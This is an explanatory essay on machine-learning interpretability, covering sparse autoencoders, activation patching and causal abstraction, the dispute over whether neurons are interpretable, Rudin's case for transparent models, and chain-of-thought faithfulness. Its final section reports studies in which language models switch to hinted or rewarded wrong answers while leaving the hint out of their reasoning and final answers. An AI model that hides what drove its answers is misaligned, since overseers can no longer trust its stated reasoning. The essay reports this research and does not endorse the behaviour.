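In a paper also published in June 2026, the physicists Gambhir and colleagues instead treat interpretability mainly as a property of a model's form. In their view, Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its real value or is 1, because the formula has the same structure. They compare interpretability to description length, the amount of information needed to specify something. By this standard, the model that flags applications with one missing document is as interpretable to the student as to the researcher.

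In their terminology, explainability covers what the parts of a model mean, because that depends on knowledge of the subject. Astronomers use a simple formula with a few adjustable parameters to describe how the density of dark matter changes with distance from the centre of a galaxy. They know how each parameter changes the curve, so the formula is interpretable, but they can't explain why the curve has that shape. The loan model would be just as interpretable with an income weight of −0.05, although any lender would want to know why higher earners seemed less likely to repay.

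The leaky loan model is also interpretable in form, at least in its second part, which only compares a number with 0.8. But the number doesn't mean what its label suggests. The physicists count this as a failure of explainability, whereas Barbiero and colleagues treat the meaning of concepts as part of interpretability itself.

A definition based on form makes it easier to compare models without first describing a user. Gambhir and colleagues rank inaccessible commercial models lowest, followed by deep networks, then simpler methods such as ensembles of decision trees, and finally formulas with few parameters. But they warn readers not to take the ranking "as gospel", because the person who designs or uses a model decides what they can interpret. Newton's law ranks near the top partly because physicists are used to reading power laws.

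## Tracing causes inside neural networks

Anyone can download Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion parameters, record every number it computes, and change any of those numbers while it runs to see how the output changes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares this to having unlimited access to a living brain. A scientist who could record and alter every brain cell might still be far from explaining a thought.

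The loan model avoids this problem because its parts, age and income, have names. In a large network, meaningful quantities may be spread across many internal variables, so even a network whose weights are all public can fail the decomposability test. A researcher has to decide what counts as a part before tracing a cause inside the network.

### Neurons, directions and learned features

The obvious part of a network to examine is the *neuron*, an internal variable that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to produce its *activation*. Language models have neurons in layers called MLPs. Each of these neurons multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the *residual stream*, a list of numbers that every layer reads and updates.

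Many researchers came to think that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes many neurons as *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in Inception v1, an image model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Someone who learns that this neuron caused a prediction still doesn't know whether the network detected a cat or a car.

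The leading explanation was *superposition*. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which is a weighted sum of neurons. The concepts would then interfere with each other to some extent.

If that is right, a researcher has to transform the activations before reading them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) lists three common ways to do this: principal components, rotations and sparse autoencoders. Principal components and rotations work as they did for the loan model's age and income, but they mix internal variables instead of input features.

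A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations h as a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from f:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Vf + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and W, V, b and d are parameters. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. For a layer with two neurons, an autoencoder might learn the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and describe the activations (6.3, 8) as 10 times the third direction. This gives (6, 8) and leaves 0.3 of the first neuron's activation unexplained.

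Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed that the method works on a commercial model. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found features that people could interpret. But the part of the activations that autoencoders leave unexplained can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activations in a single layer with the rebuilt ones usually makes a model as bad at predicting the next word as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Bushnaq thinks many people missed this because papers reported the rise in loss on a linear scale, although a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

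| Unit | How to get it from the activations | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | read it directly | nothing, but it may mix several concepts |
| One direction | take a weighted sum | everything perpendicular to it |
| All directions after a rotation | change the coordinates | nothing, but someone has to choose the rotation |
| Autoencoder features | encode with a trained network | the difference between h and ĥ |

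Readable features may also be poor evidence of what a network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Sparse autoencoders and other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

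### Swapping a value between two inputs

A feature can vary with a concept without affecting the output. Researchers test for an effect with an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching. They run the network on two inputs, copy the value of an internal variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first computes s = a + b and then adds c. For the input 2, 3, 4, s is 5 and the output is 9. For 7, 1, 5, s is 8 and the output is 13. Copying s = 8 into the first run should give 8 + 4 = 12, which is not the right sum for either input. Other explanations predict other results:

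| What the copied variable holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b, to which the network adds c | 12 |
| b + c, to which the network adds a | 8 |
| a + b, but the output doesn't depend on it | 9 |
| the whole sum | 13 |

One swap could give the predicted output by chance, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

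The proposed explanation can be right even if no neuron holds s. Suppose the network has two neurons,

n₁ = 0.8s − 0.6c

n₂ = 0.6s + 0.8c

and its output is 0.2n₁ + 1.4n₂, which equals s + c. The activations are 1.6 and 6.2 for the first input, and 3.4 and 8.8 for the second. Copying only the first neuron's activation gives 9.36, copying only the second's gives 12.64, and copying both gives 13. A researcher who tested only neurons would conclude that the network doesn't compute a + b.

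Rotating the coordinates recovers both quantities, because 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂ equals s and −0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂ equals c. The researcher can then set s to 8, leave c at 4, and convert back to neuron activations, which are 4 and 8. The output is 0.8 + 11.2 = 12, as predicted.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The rotation in this example is an *alignment map*, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, with separate coordinates for each variable of a proposed algorithm. If interventions on these coordinates always have the same effect as the matching interventions on the algorithm, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Geiger and colleagues write this condition as

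τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. "Run" gives the values of all the variables, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. In the example, i sets the neurons to 4 and 8, and ω(i) sets s to 8. Both sides then have s = 8, c = 4 and an output of 12.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement of this kind "does not say where each high-level variable is represented". A stricter version, *constructive* abstraction, therefore assigns each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap. Trained networks often fail the stricter version. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that receives two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares the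 objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for these steps, but rotating one layer was enough to reveal the steps.

In practice, a program has to find the rotation. *Distributed alignment search* starts with an arbitrary one and adjusts it by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The search therefore trains the map between the algorithm and the network to pass the same test that is meant to show whether the explanation is true. If the map is flexible enough, it may pass regardless of what the network computes.

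### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen. If the alignment map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task matches any network under five assumptions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one after another, as it is for all finite strings of text.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
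3. In every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network already solves the task.

The match covers swaps between real inputs, including swaps built on earlier swaps, and these are the swaps researchers normally test. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost certainly holds for newly initialized transformers, the networks behind most language models. The third assumption can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

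The proof relies on the step that converts coordinates back into activations. A swap mixes coordinates from different inputs. Because the coordinates keep all the information about the inputs, they can be used to identify which input each piece came from, and the algorithm then determines what the output should be. Some set of activations produces that output, and an unrestricted map can send the mixture to those activations. It can do the same separately for every other mixture. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

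The sum network is a small example of how a map can carry out an algorithm's computation. An odd but correct way to add three numbers a, b and c is to compute t = a − b and then add 2b + c. Suppose the network has a third neuron that stores b but has no effect on the output. For the input 7, 1, 5, t is 6. Copying this value into the run for 2, 3, 4 should give 6 + 6 + 4 = 16.

A map can calculate t = a − b as s − 2b, even though no neuron in the network holds a − b. After the swap, converting back to neurons requires s = t + 2b = 12. The first two neurons now hold s = 12 and c = 4, and the output is 16, as predicted. The prediction matches the output for every pair of inputs, although it is the map that doubles b, and the network does not use b after computing s.

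This trick needs the third neuron. Without it, the inputs 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 4 would produce identical activations, but the odd algorithm predicts 16 for the first after the swap and 18 for the second. No map could give both predictions from the same activations, which is why the theorem assumes that layers don't lose information.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps to test this. They used the task with two pairs of objects, a network with 16 neurons per layer, and maps made from reversible neural networks. The answer is always yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. On a network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in the best of five runs.

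They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and then picks one. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialized models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but these models can't, so the result goes beyond the theorem. A flexible map can apparently learn the task itself and write the answers into the activations during the swap.

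The maps failed in some cases. One proposed algorithm for the pairs task copies the first object unchanged and does everything else in one step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, and further experiments suggested that the maps were too small. In the names task, a map trained on one set of names failed when the test used different names. Researchers can therefore check a map by testing it on new names, since a map that has captured how the network handles names in general should work for those too. This check is only partial, because the successful maps had already worked on unseen sentences with familiar names.

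### What linear maps assume

Distributed alignment search normally uses rotations, which are linear, so each new coordinate is a sum of activations multiplied by fixed weights. A linear map can't assign each mixture its own independently chosen output, so the proof's construction doesn't work with one. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps matched the largest Pythia model almost perfectly only once it was fully trained and could do the task.

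This restriction doesn't rule out every false match. The map for the odd way of adding is linear, and it works because the network and the algorithm only add and subtract. A linear map couldn't produce such a match for an algorithm that has to check whether two objects are equal, because no weighted sum can test equality. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these maps had learned part of it.

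Using linear maps assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks encode each variable in directions of their activation space. A linear search will miss a variable that the network stores some other way. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. As of August 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly.

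Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes two experiments on common language models. Researchers often *steer* a model by adding a vector to its activations, for instance to make its answers negative in tone. If directions stood for concepts, adding more of the vector should strengthen the same effect. Hewitt found a vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

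Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so one could object that they are unnatural and that a network might never use such directions in ordinary text. Hewitt replies that nobody has a good definition of a natural direction, and that trained vectors steer better than the usual alternatives. The experiments show that networks can respond to a direction in very nonlinear ways, but not how often this happens without intervention. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

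Sutter and colleagues therefore leave researchers to choose between linear maps, which may miss what a network does, and unrestricted maps, which can find algorithms the network doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues make the definition relative to a class of permitted maps, and think the choice of class should depend on what the explanation is for. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that changing the coordinates inside a causal model gives a new model with the same overall behaviour, so finding one successful match still doesn't exclude others.

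### The dispute over neurons

Researchers would have fewer transformations to choose from if neurons were meaningful, but early evidence suggested that few are. *Towards Monosemanticity* scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

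That view began to change in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to produce. For example, the neuron for cats and cars seems to detect a V shape they share.

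Cammarata examined what makes neurons fire in Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or *pole*, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one concept that grew by sensible steps, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata describes the 90% figure as a rough guide rather than a precise measurement.

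In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, measured what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes unrelated subjects, but it adds the word "John" in both cases.

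The earlier view and this result can therefore both be true. Someone tracing the answer "John" can read the neuron's contribution, but must look further back to learn whether the subject was passwords or the Bible. They will also rarely find a single responsible neuron, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

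Neurons can be useful even without a complete explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to steer models about as well as trained methods did, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Some of the disagreement may come from looking at different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, so overlapping features there are compatible with neurons that have fairly little interference.

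*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Goodfire, tested how many neurons matter at once in a model that sends each *token*, a word or part of a word, to a few groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, an AI judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is usually easy to rule out. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

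Their test left out one expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that with this expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8%. The post also reports how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

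Other researchers doubt that readable neurons bring anyone close to understanding a whole model. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His figure doesn't directly conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because a label for each neuron doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a person would need more than six days to read the labels of the 286,000 neurons behind a single token, at 2 seconds each.

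## Transparent models versus explanations of opaque ones

A lender that wants to use a large neural network can't wait until someone has labelled its neurons and worked out how they combine. In practice it will run a second program that explains the network's decisions. Rudin argues that for serious decisions, such as those about bail, parole or medical treatment, people should not use the network at all. The argument has three premises:

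1. A post-hoc explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere. If it did, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. A wrong explanation does harm when the decision is serious.
3. Transparent models are often as accurate as opaque ones.

Rudin concludes that people should build transparent models for these decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

### Agreement on 90% of cases

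*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Researchers often measure it as the share of cases in which a simple model built to imitate the opaque one gives the same output. For example, Rudin notes that an imitation that agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case in ten. Rudin argues that people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

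Suppose a lender's network approves 900 applications and refuses 100, and a small decision tree gives the same answer in 900 of the 1,000 cases. If the 100 mismatches are randomly distributed, the tree is wrong about roughly 10 of the refusals, but it could be wrong about all 100. The explanation "the network approves everyone" also has a fidelity of 90%, yet it is wrong about every refused applicant, and those are the people most likely to ask for an explanation.

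However, the lender can easily catch this kind of error, because it has both outputs for each applicant and can check that they agree before it sends an explanation. Applicants whose outputs disagree would then get no explanation, rather than one that contradicts their decision.

The check doesn't detect an explanation that reaches the right output from the wrong features. Rudin thinks this happened with COMPAS, a secret risk score that American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model that imitated COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an imitation can use race to reproduce scores that came from other features. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

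An explanation can also be correct but leave out nearly everything. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image matter for each label, but not why those parts indicate a dog rather than a flute.

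The first premise is therefore sound for explanations that try to imitate a whole model. It doesn't cover narrower explanations, which can be exactly right without being equivalent to the model. The lender's letter about an income of 44 is true however the model treats other applicants, and a sufficient reason guarantees one decision without revealing the rest of the rule. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, since an extra 4,000 a year may be easy for one applicant to earn and impossible for another. The letter is then less useful to some people, but it is still true.

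### Correct explanations that disagree

Different explanation methods can give conflicting accounts of the same decision even when none of them has made a mistake. Suppose a model approves anyone who owns a home or has a guarantor, and an applicant has both.

| Method | Home | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature and record the change in the output | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, compared with someone who has neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
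| One smallest sufficient reason | enough by itself | left out |

The first method finds that neither feature mattered, because the applicant would still qualify if only one were removed. The second gives the two features equal credit. The third picks one feature that guarantees approval, and it could equally have picked the guarantor. All three results are correct answers to different questions about the model.

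The disagreement is still a problem for the applicant, who usually sees only one of these results and doesn't know which question it answers. A lender could also choose the method whose results suit it best. If the rule were public, anyone could read "a home or a guarantor" and see why the three results differ. This problem supports Rudin's case better than the 90% example does, because no fidelity check would expose it.

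People also can't use some attributions to answer the questions they most want to ask. Many methods, including SHAP, are *complete*, meaning that their attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a starting value. They are also *linear*, so adding two models together adds their attributions. Despite their appeal, these properties leave a lot undetermined.

The original loan model gives 0.04 points for each year of age, and the SHAP attribution for the 30-year-old's age is −0.4. Suppose a second lender uses the same formula except between the ages of 25 and 35, where the points for age fall from 1.4 to 1.0 instead of rising from 1.0 to 1.4. Both models give a 30-year-old 1.2 points for age. If the applicants between 25 and 35 are evenly distributed around 30, both models also give an average of 1.6 points for age over all applicants, so the attribution is −0.4 in both.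 Yet turning 31 would raise the applicant's score by 0.04 with the first lender and lower it by 0.04 with the second.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024. They showed that for a class of models as flexible as neural networks, attributions from any complete and linear method can be no better than random guessing for inferring whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. Barbiero and colleagues, who cite this work, say this happens because an opaque model can combine its features in infinitely many ways that produce almost identical predictions.

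The theorem applies to what someone can infer from the attribution alone. If they also know that the model is a weighted sum, as in the original loan model, a negative attribution for a below-average age shows that being older helps. Anyone who can run the model can instead enter an age of 31 and check the output directly. The theorem therefore counts against using attributions as general-purpose explanations, but not against testing the model to answer a specific question.

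### Harm from wrong explanations

The second premise sounds obvious, but most of Rudin's examples are about wrong predictions, not wrong explanations. For example, during the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter. BreezoMeter kept its model secret, so nobody outside the company could find out why it rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars.

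Typing errors are another example. Staff enter the 130 or more factors in COMPAS by hand. If they get each one wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin reports that such errors have sometimes determined bail decisions. A published formula with 130 inputs would lead to just as many errors, and the simplest way to reduce them is to use fewer inputs. But with a published formula, a defendant's lawyer could work out whether a particular error had changed the score.

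One of Rudin's own cases suggests that imperfect explanations can prevent harm. A neural network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed this. A saliency map that highlights a printed word is enough to alert a doctor to the problem, even if it doesn't show how the network uses the word.

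Transparency doesn't guarantee that people notice mistakes. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people who saw a pricing model's coefficients were sometimes worse at correcting its badly wrong price for an apartment with three bathrooms than people who didn't. Rudin's second premise is plausible, especially for someone who has to contest a decision, but she gives no data on how often wrong explanations cause harm or useful ones prevent it.

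### Accuracy on tables

Rudin argues that the common assumption that a more transparent model must be less accurate is a myth, at least for data in tables whose columns have clear meanings.

The best-known case is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model that predicted who would fail to repay, and then to explain it. They didn't ask for a transparent model because they didn't expect one to be good enough. Rudin's team submitted one anyway, an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won a prize. According to Rudin, transparent models performed as well as opaque ones on the FICO data.

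A second case is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if they are

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

CORELS chooses the list with the lowest value of

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

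With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. The resulting model had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. This is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but weak evidence about neural networks. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that people could probably understand its formula if the company published it.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate transparent models exist. When data are limited, there are usually many models that are about equally accurate but make somewhat different predictions. Rudin calls these models the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Accurate simple models may therefore be common, but a particular problem may not have one, and finding one can take a lot of computing.

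Transparency can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find faults in its data. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, using records from as far back as the 1890s. On the same version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data improved accuracy much more.

Billa and colleagues published a far broader comparison in January 2026. They tested 16 transparent methods on 216 real datasets, nine for predicting numbers and seven for yes-or-no outcomes. The *explainable boosting machine*, a generalized additive model built from many small trees, was the most accurate at predicting numbers. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was in the second group, and linear models and single decision trees were in the last. For yes-or-no outcomes, the boosting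 machine was slightly ahead, and most of the other methods were hard to rank.

The benchmark included no opaque models, so it can't show whether transparency reduces accuracy. It does show that the choice of transparent model matters a great deal when the outcome is a number, and that the simplest kinds often perform worse. For comparisons with opaque models, Billa and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kruschel and colleagues, which they describe as strong evidence against a general trade-off between transparency and accuracy for additive models.

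Huynh and colleagues' decision tree for DNA also came within a percentage point of a transformer once it had well-designed features. But in the 1990s pneumonia project, neural networks ranked patients by risk clearly better than logistic regression did. The evidence for Rudin's third premise is therefore strong for tabular data, provided that developers put work into the features and use flexible transparent models such as GAMs. Small differences can still matter. A lender that decides a million applications a year makes 10,000 more mistakes for each percentage point of accuracy it gives up.

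### Accuracy on images and language

For images, where single pixels mean little, Rudin describes a network by Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training images. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, it matches the bird's head, throat and feathers to stored examples of that species and adds up the similarity scores. The network determines the label from these comparisons, so they are not a post-hoc explanation.

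Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. The final sum is transparent, but the similarity scores that go into it are only partly so, because a deep network still calculates them and might match two patches for reasons that would make no sense to a birdwatcher.

For language, Barbiero and colleagues make a much stronger claim in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, calling the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". They support this with small language models trained on simple stories. Each of the four transparent models scores the text on 623 named concepts and uses a linear formula to predict the next token from those scores. Three of them also have a *residual*, a second component that can use information the concepts don't capture.

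The experiment measured *perplexity* on new text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 4.2 million | the baseline |
| Concepts only | 4.9 million | over 10 times the baseline |
| Concepts and an unrestricted residual | 9.8 million | within a small factor of the baseline |
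| Design based on the existing model Steerling | 6.1 million | within a small factor of the baseline |
| New design with an isolated residual | 6.0 million | the lowest of the four |

The paper's summary describes the new models as matching the ordinary one, but its results section reports only that they close most of the gap. A bigger problem for the claim is that most of the best model's accuracy comes from the residual, which nobody can read. When the researchers switched the residual off, perplexity rose to roughly the level of the concepts-only model. A person who knew all 623 concept scores would still predict the next token poorly.

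In the new design, training the residual doesn't alter the concept component, and changing a concept affects the output about twice as much as it does with an unrestricted residual. A user can therefore steer the model through its concepts without understanding everything it does. This is useful, but the result is closer to an opaque model with some reliable controls than to a transparent model.

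Barbiero and colleagues also examined Steerling-8B, the largest concept-based model available when they wrote. It has about 33,000 concepts that its developers defined with labelled data and 101,000 that it learned without labels. About 500 of the labelled concepts account for nearly all of that group's influence on a prediction. Restricting the model to 16 concepts made this influence easier to inspect but worsened the model's predictions.

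Nobody has yet shown that a transparent language model can match an opaque one. The models in the perplexity experiment had at most 10 million parameters and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for models thousands of times larger. Rudin's advice to use a transparent model is practical for a loan decision, but no transparent model can currently replace a general-purpose chatbot.

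### Explaining without revealing the mechanism

Lipton defends post-hoc explanations, arguing that they can be informative without showing how a model works. A doctor may learn something from seeing three past patients whom a network treats as similar to the current one, even if the doctor can't follow the calculation. Such explanations also resemble the reasons people give for their own decisions, which others accept every day.

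Comparing models with people also gives reasons to prefer a transparent model to explanations of an opaque one. Lipton warns that human explanations are often misleading, citing hiring and admissions decisions that people attributed to qualities such as originality when the real reason was discrimination. A developer could similarly train an explanation program to be convincing but misleading. People also accept a loan officer's explanations partly because nobody can inspect the officer's reasoning directly, whereas a lender can often replace an opaque network with a transparent model.

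The computer scientists Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev challenge Rudin from another direction. They argue that even transparent models need explaining, because reading one doesn't always reveal why it made a decision. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a permanent job and a home, or a guarantor and savings. A decision tree for this rule might check the four conditions in that order. An applicant with a job, a guarantor and savings but no home passes through four tests:

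job: yes → home: no → guarantor: yes → savings: yes → approved

The guarantor and the savings were enough, and the other two tests made no difference, but someone who reads this path as the explanation might think that the job helped. With more features, a path can contain many more irrelevant tests.

This is a good reason not to treat a printed model as a complete explanation. Transparent and opaque models still differ, though, because a program can quickly find and remove the irrelevant tests in a single tree, while the same task is often infeasible for a large neural network.

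### What people expect from an explanation

Research on how people explain things to each other suggests that a complete account of a model would be a poor explanation for most people. Tim Miller reviewed work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that everyday explanations share several features. Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter applied similar ideas to machine learning in 2019.

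Good explanations are *contrastive*, because people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Suppose the loan model refuses a 20-year-old with an income of 40. If the applicant asks why a 30-year-old friend with the same income got a loan, the answer is age, but if they ask about a 20-year-old colleague who earns 60 and got one, the answer is income. Each answer is only a partial explanation of the refusal.

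Explanations are also *selective*, because people pick one or two causes out of many, and *social*, because the choice depends on what the listener already knows and wants. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare simplified models of an opaque system to a do-it-yourself kit. An expert can use these models to answer particular questions, but giving someone a model does not by itself answer their question.

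On this view, Rudin's recommendation solves only part of the problem. The loan formula contains everything needed to answer both of the applicant's questions, but someone still has to choose the comparison and do the arithmetic. A program could also answer both questions without an approximation, by running an opaque model on the friend's and the colleague's details.

Selection also creates an opportunity for abuse. A lender that wants to avoid complaints about age discrimination could always explain refusals by comparing applicants with people who earn more. Every explanation would be true, and outsiders might not notice that the explanations left out age, though they would if they had the formula. So although contrastive explanations are better for the people who receive them, a transparent model is more useful for checking whoever gives them.

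### Language models that write out their reasoning

Developers now train many language models to write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model then uses this text as input while producing the answer, so the text can be one of the answer's causes, unlike an ordinary post-hoc explanation. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer.

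Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor chose it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose those answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

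Newer results are higher but vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

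How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged hints that came from unauthorised access to the answers 79.4% of the time, but only 35.5% of the time when the hint was that they had given the same answer before. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the text to find ordinary biases, because consistency with earlier answers is a much more common influence than unauthorised access.

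These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its 2025 result. Young suggests three possible reasons: the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same answers a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. The two studies therefore do not show that models became three times as faithful.

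A user who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint. A rougher keyword search found signs of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing the information, although a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning behind it anyway.

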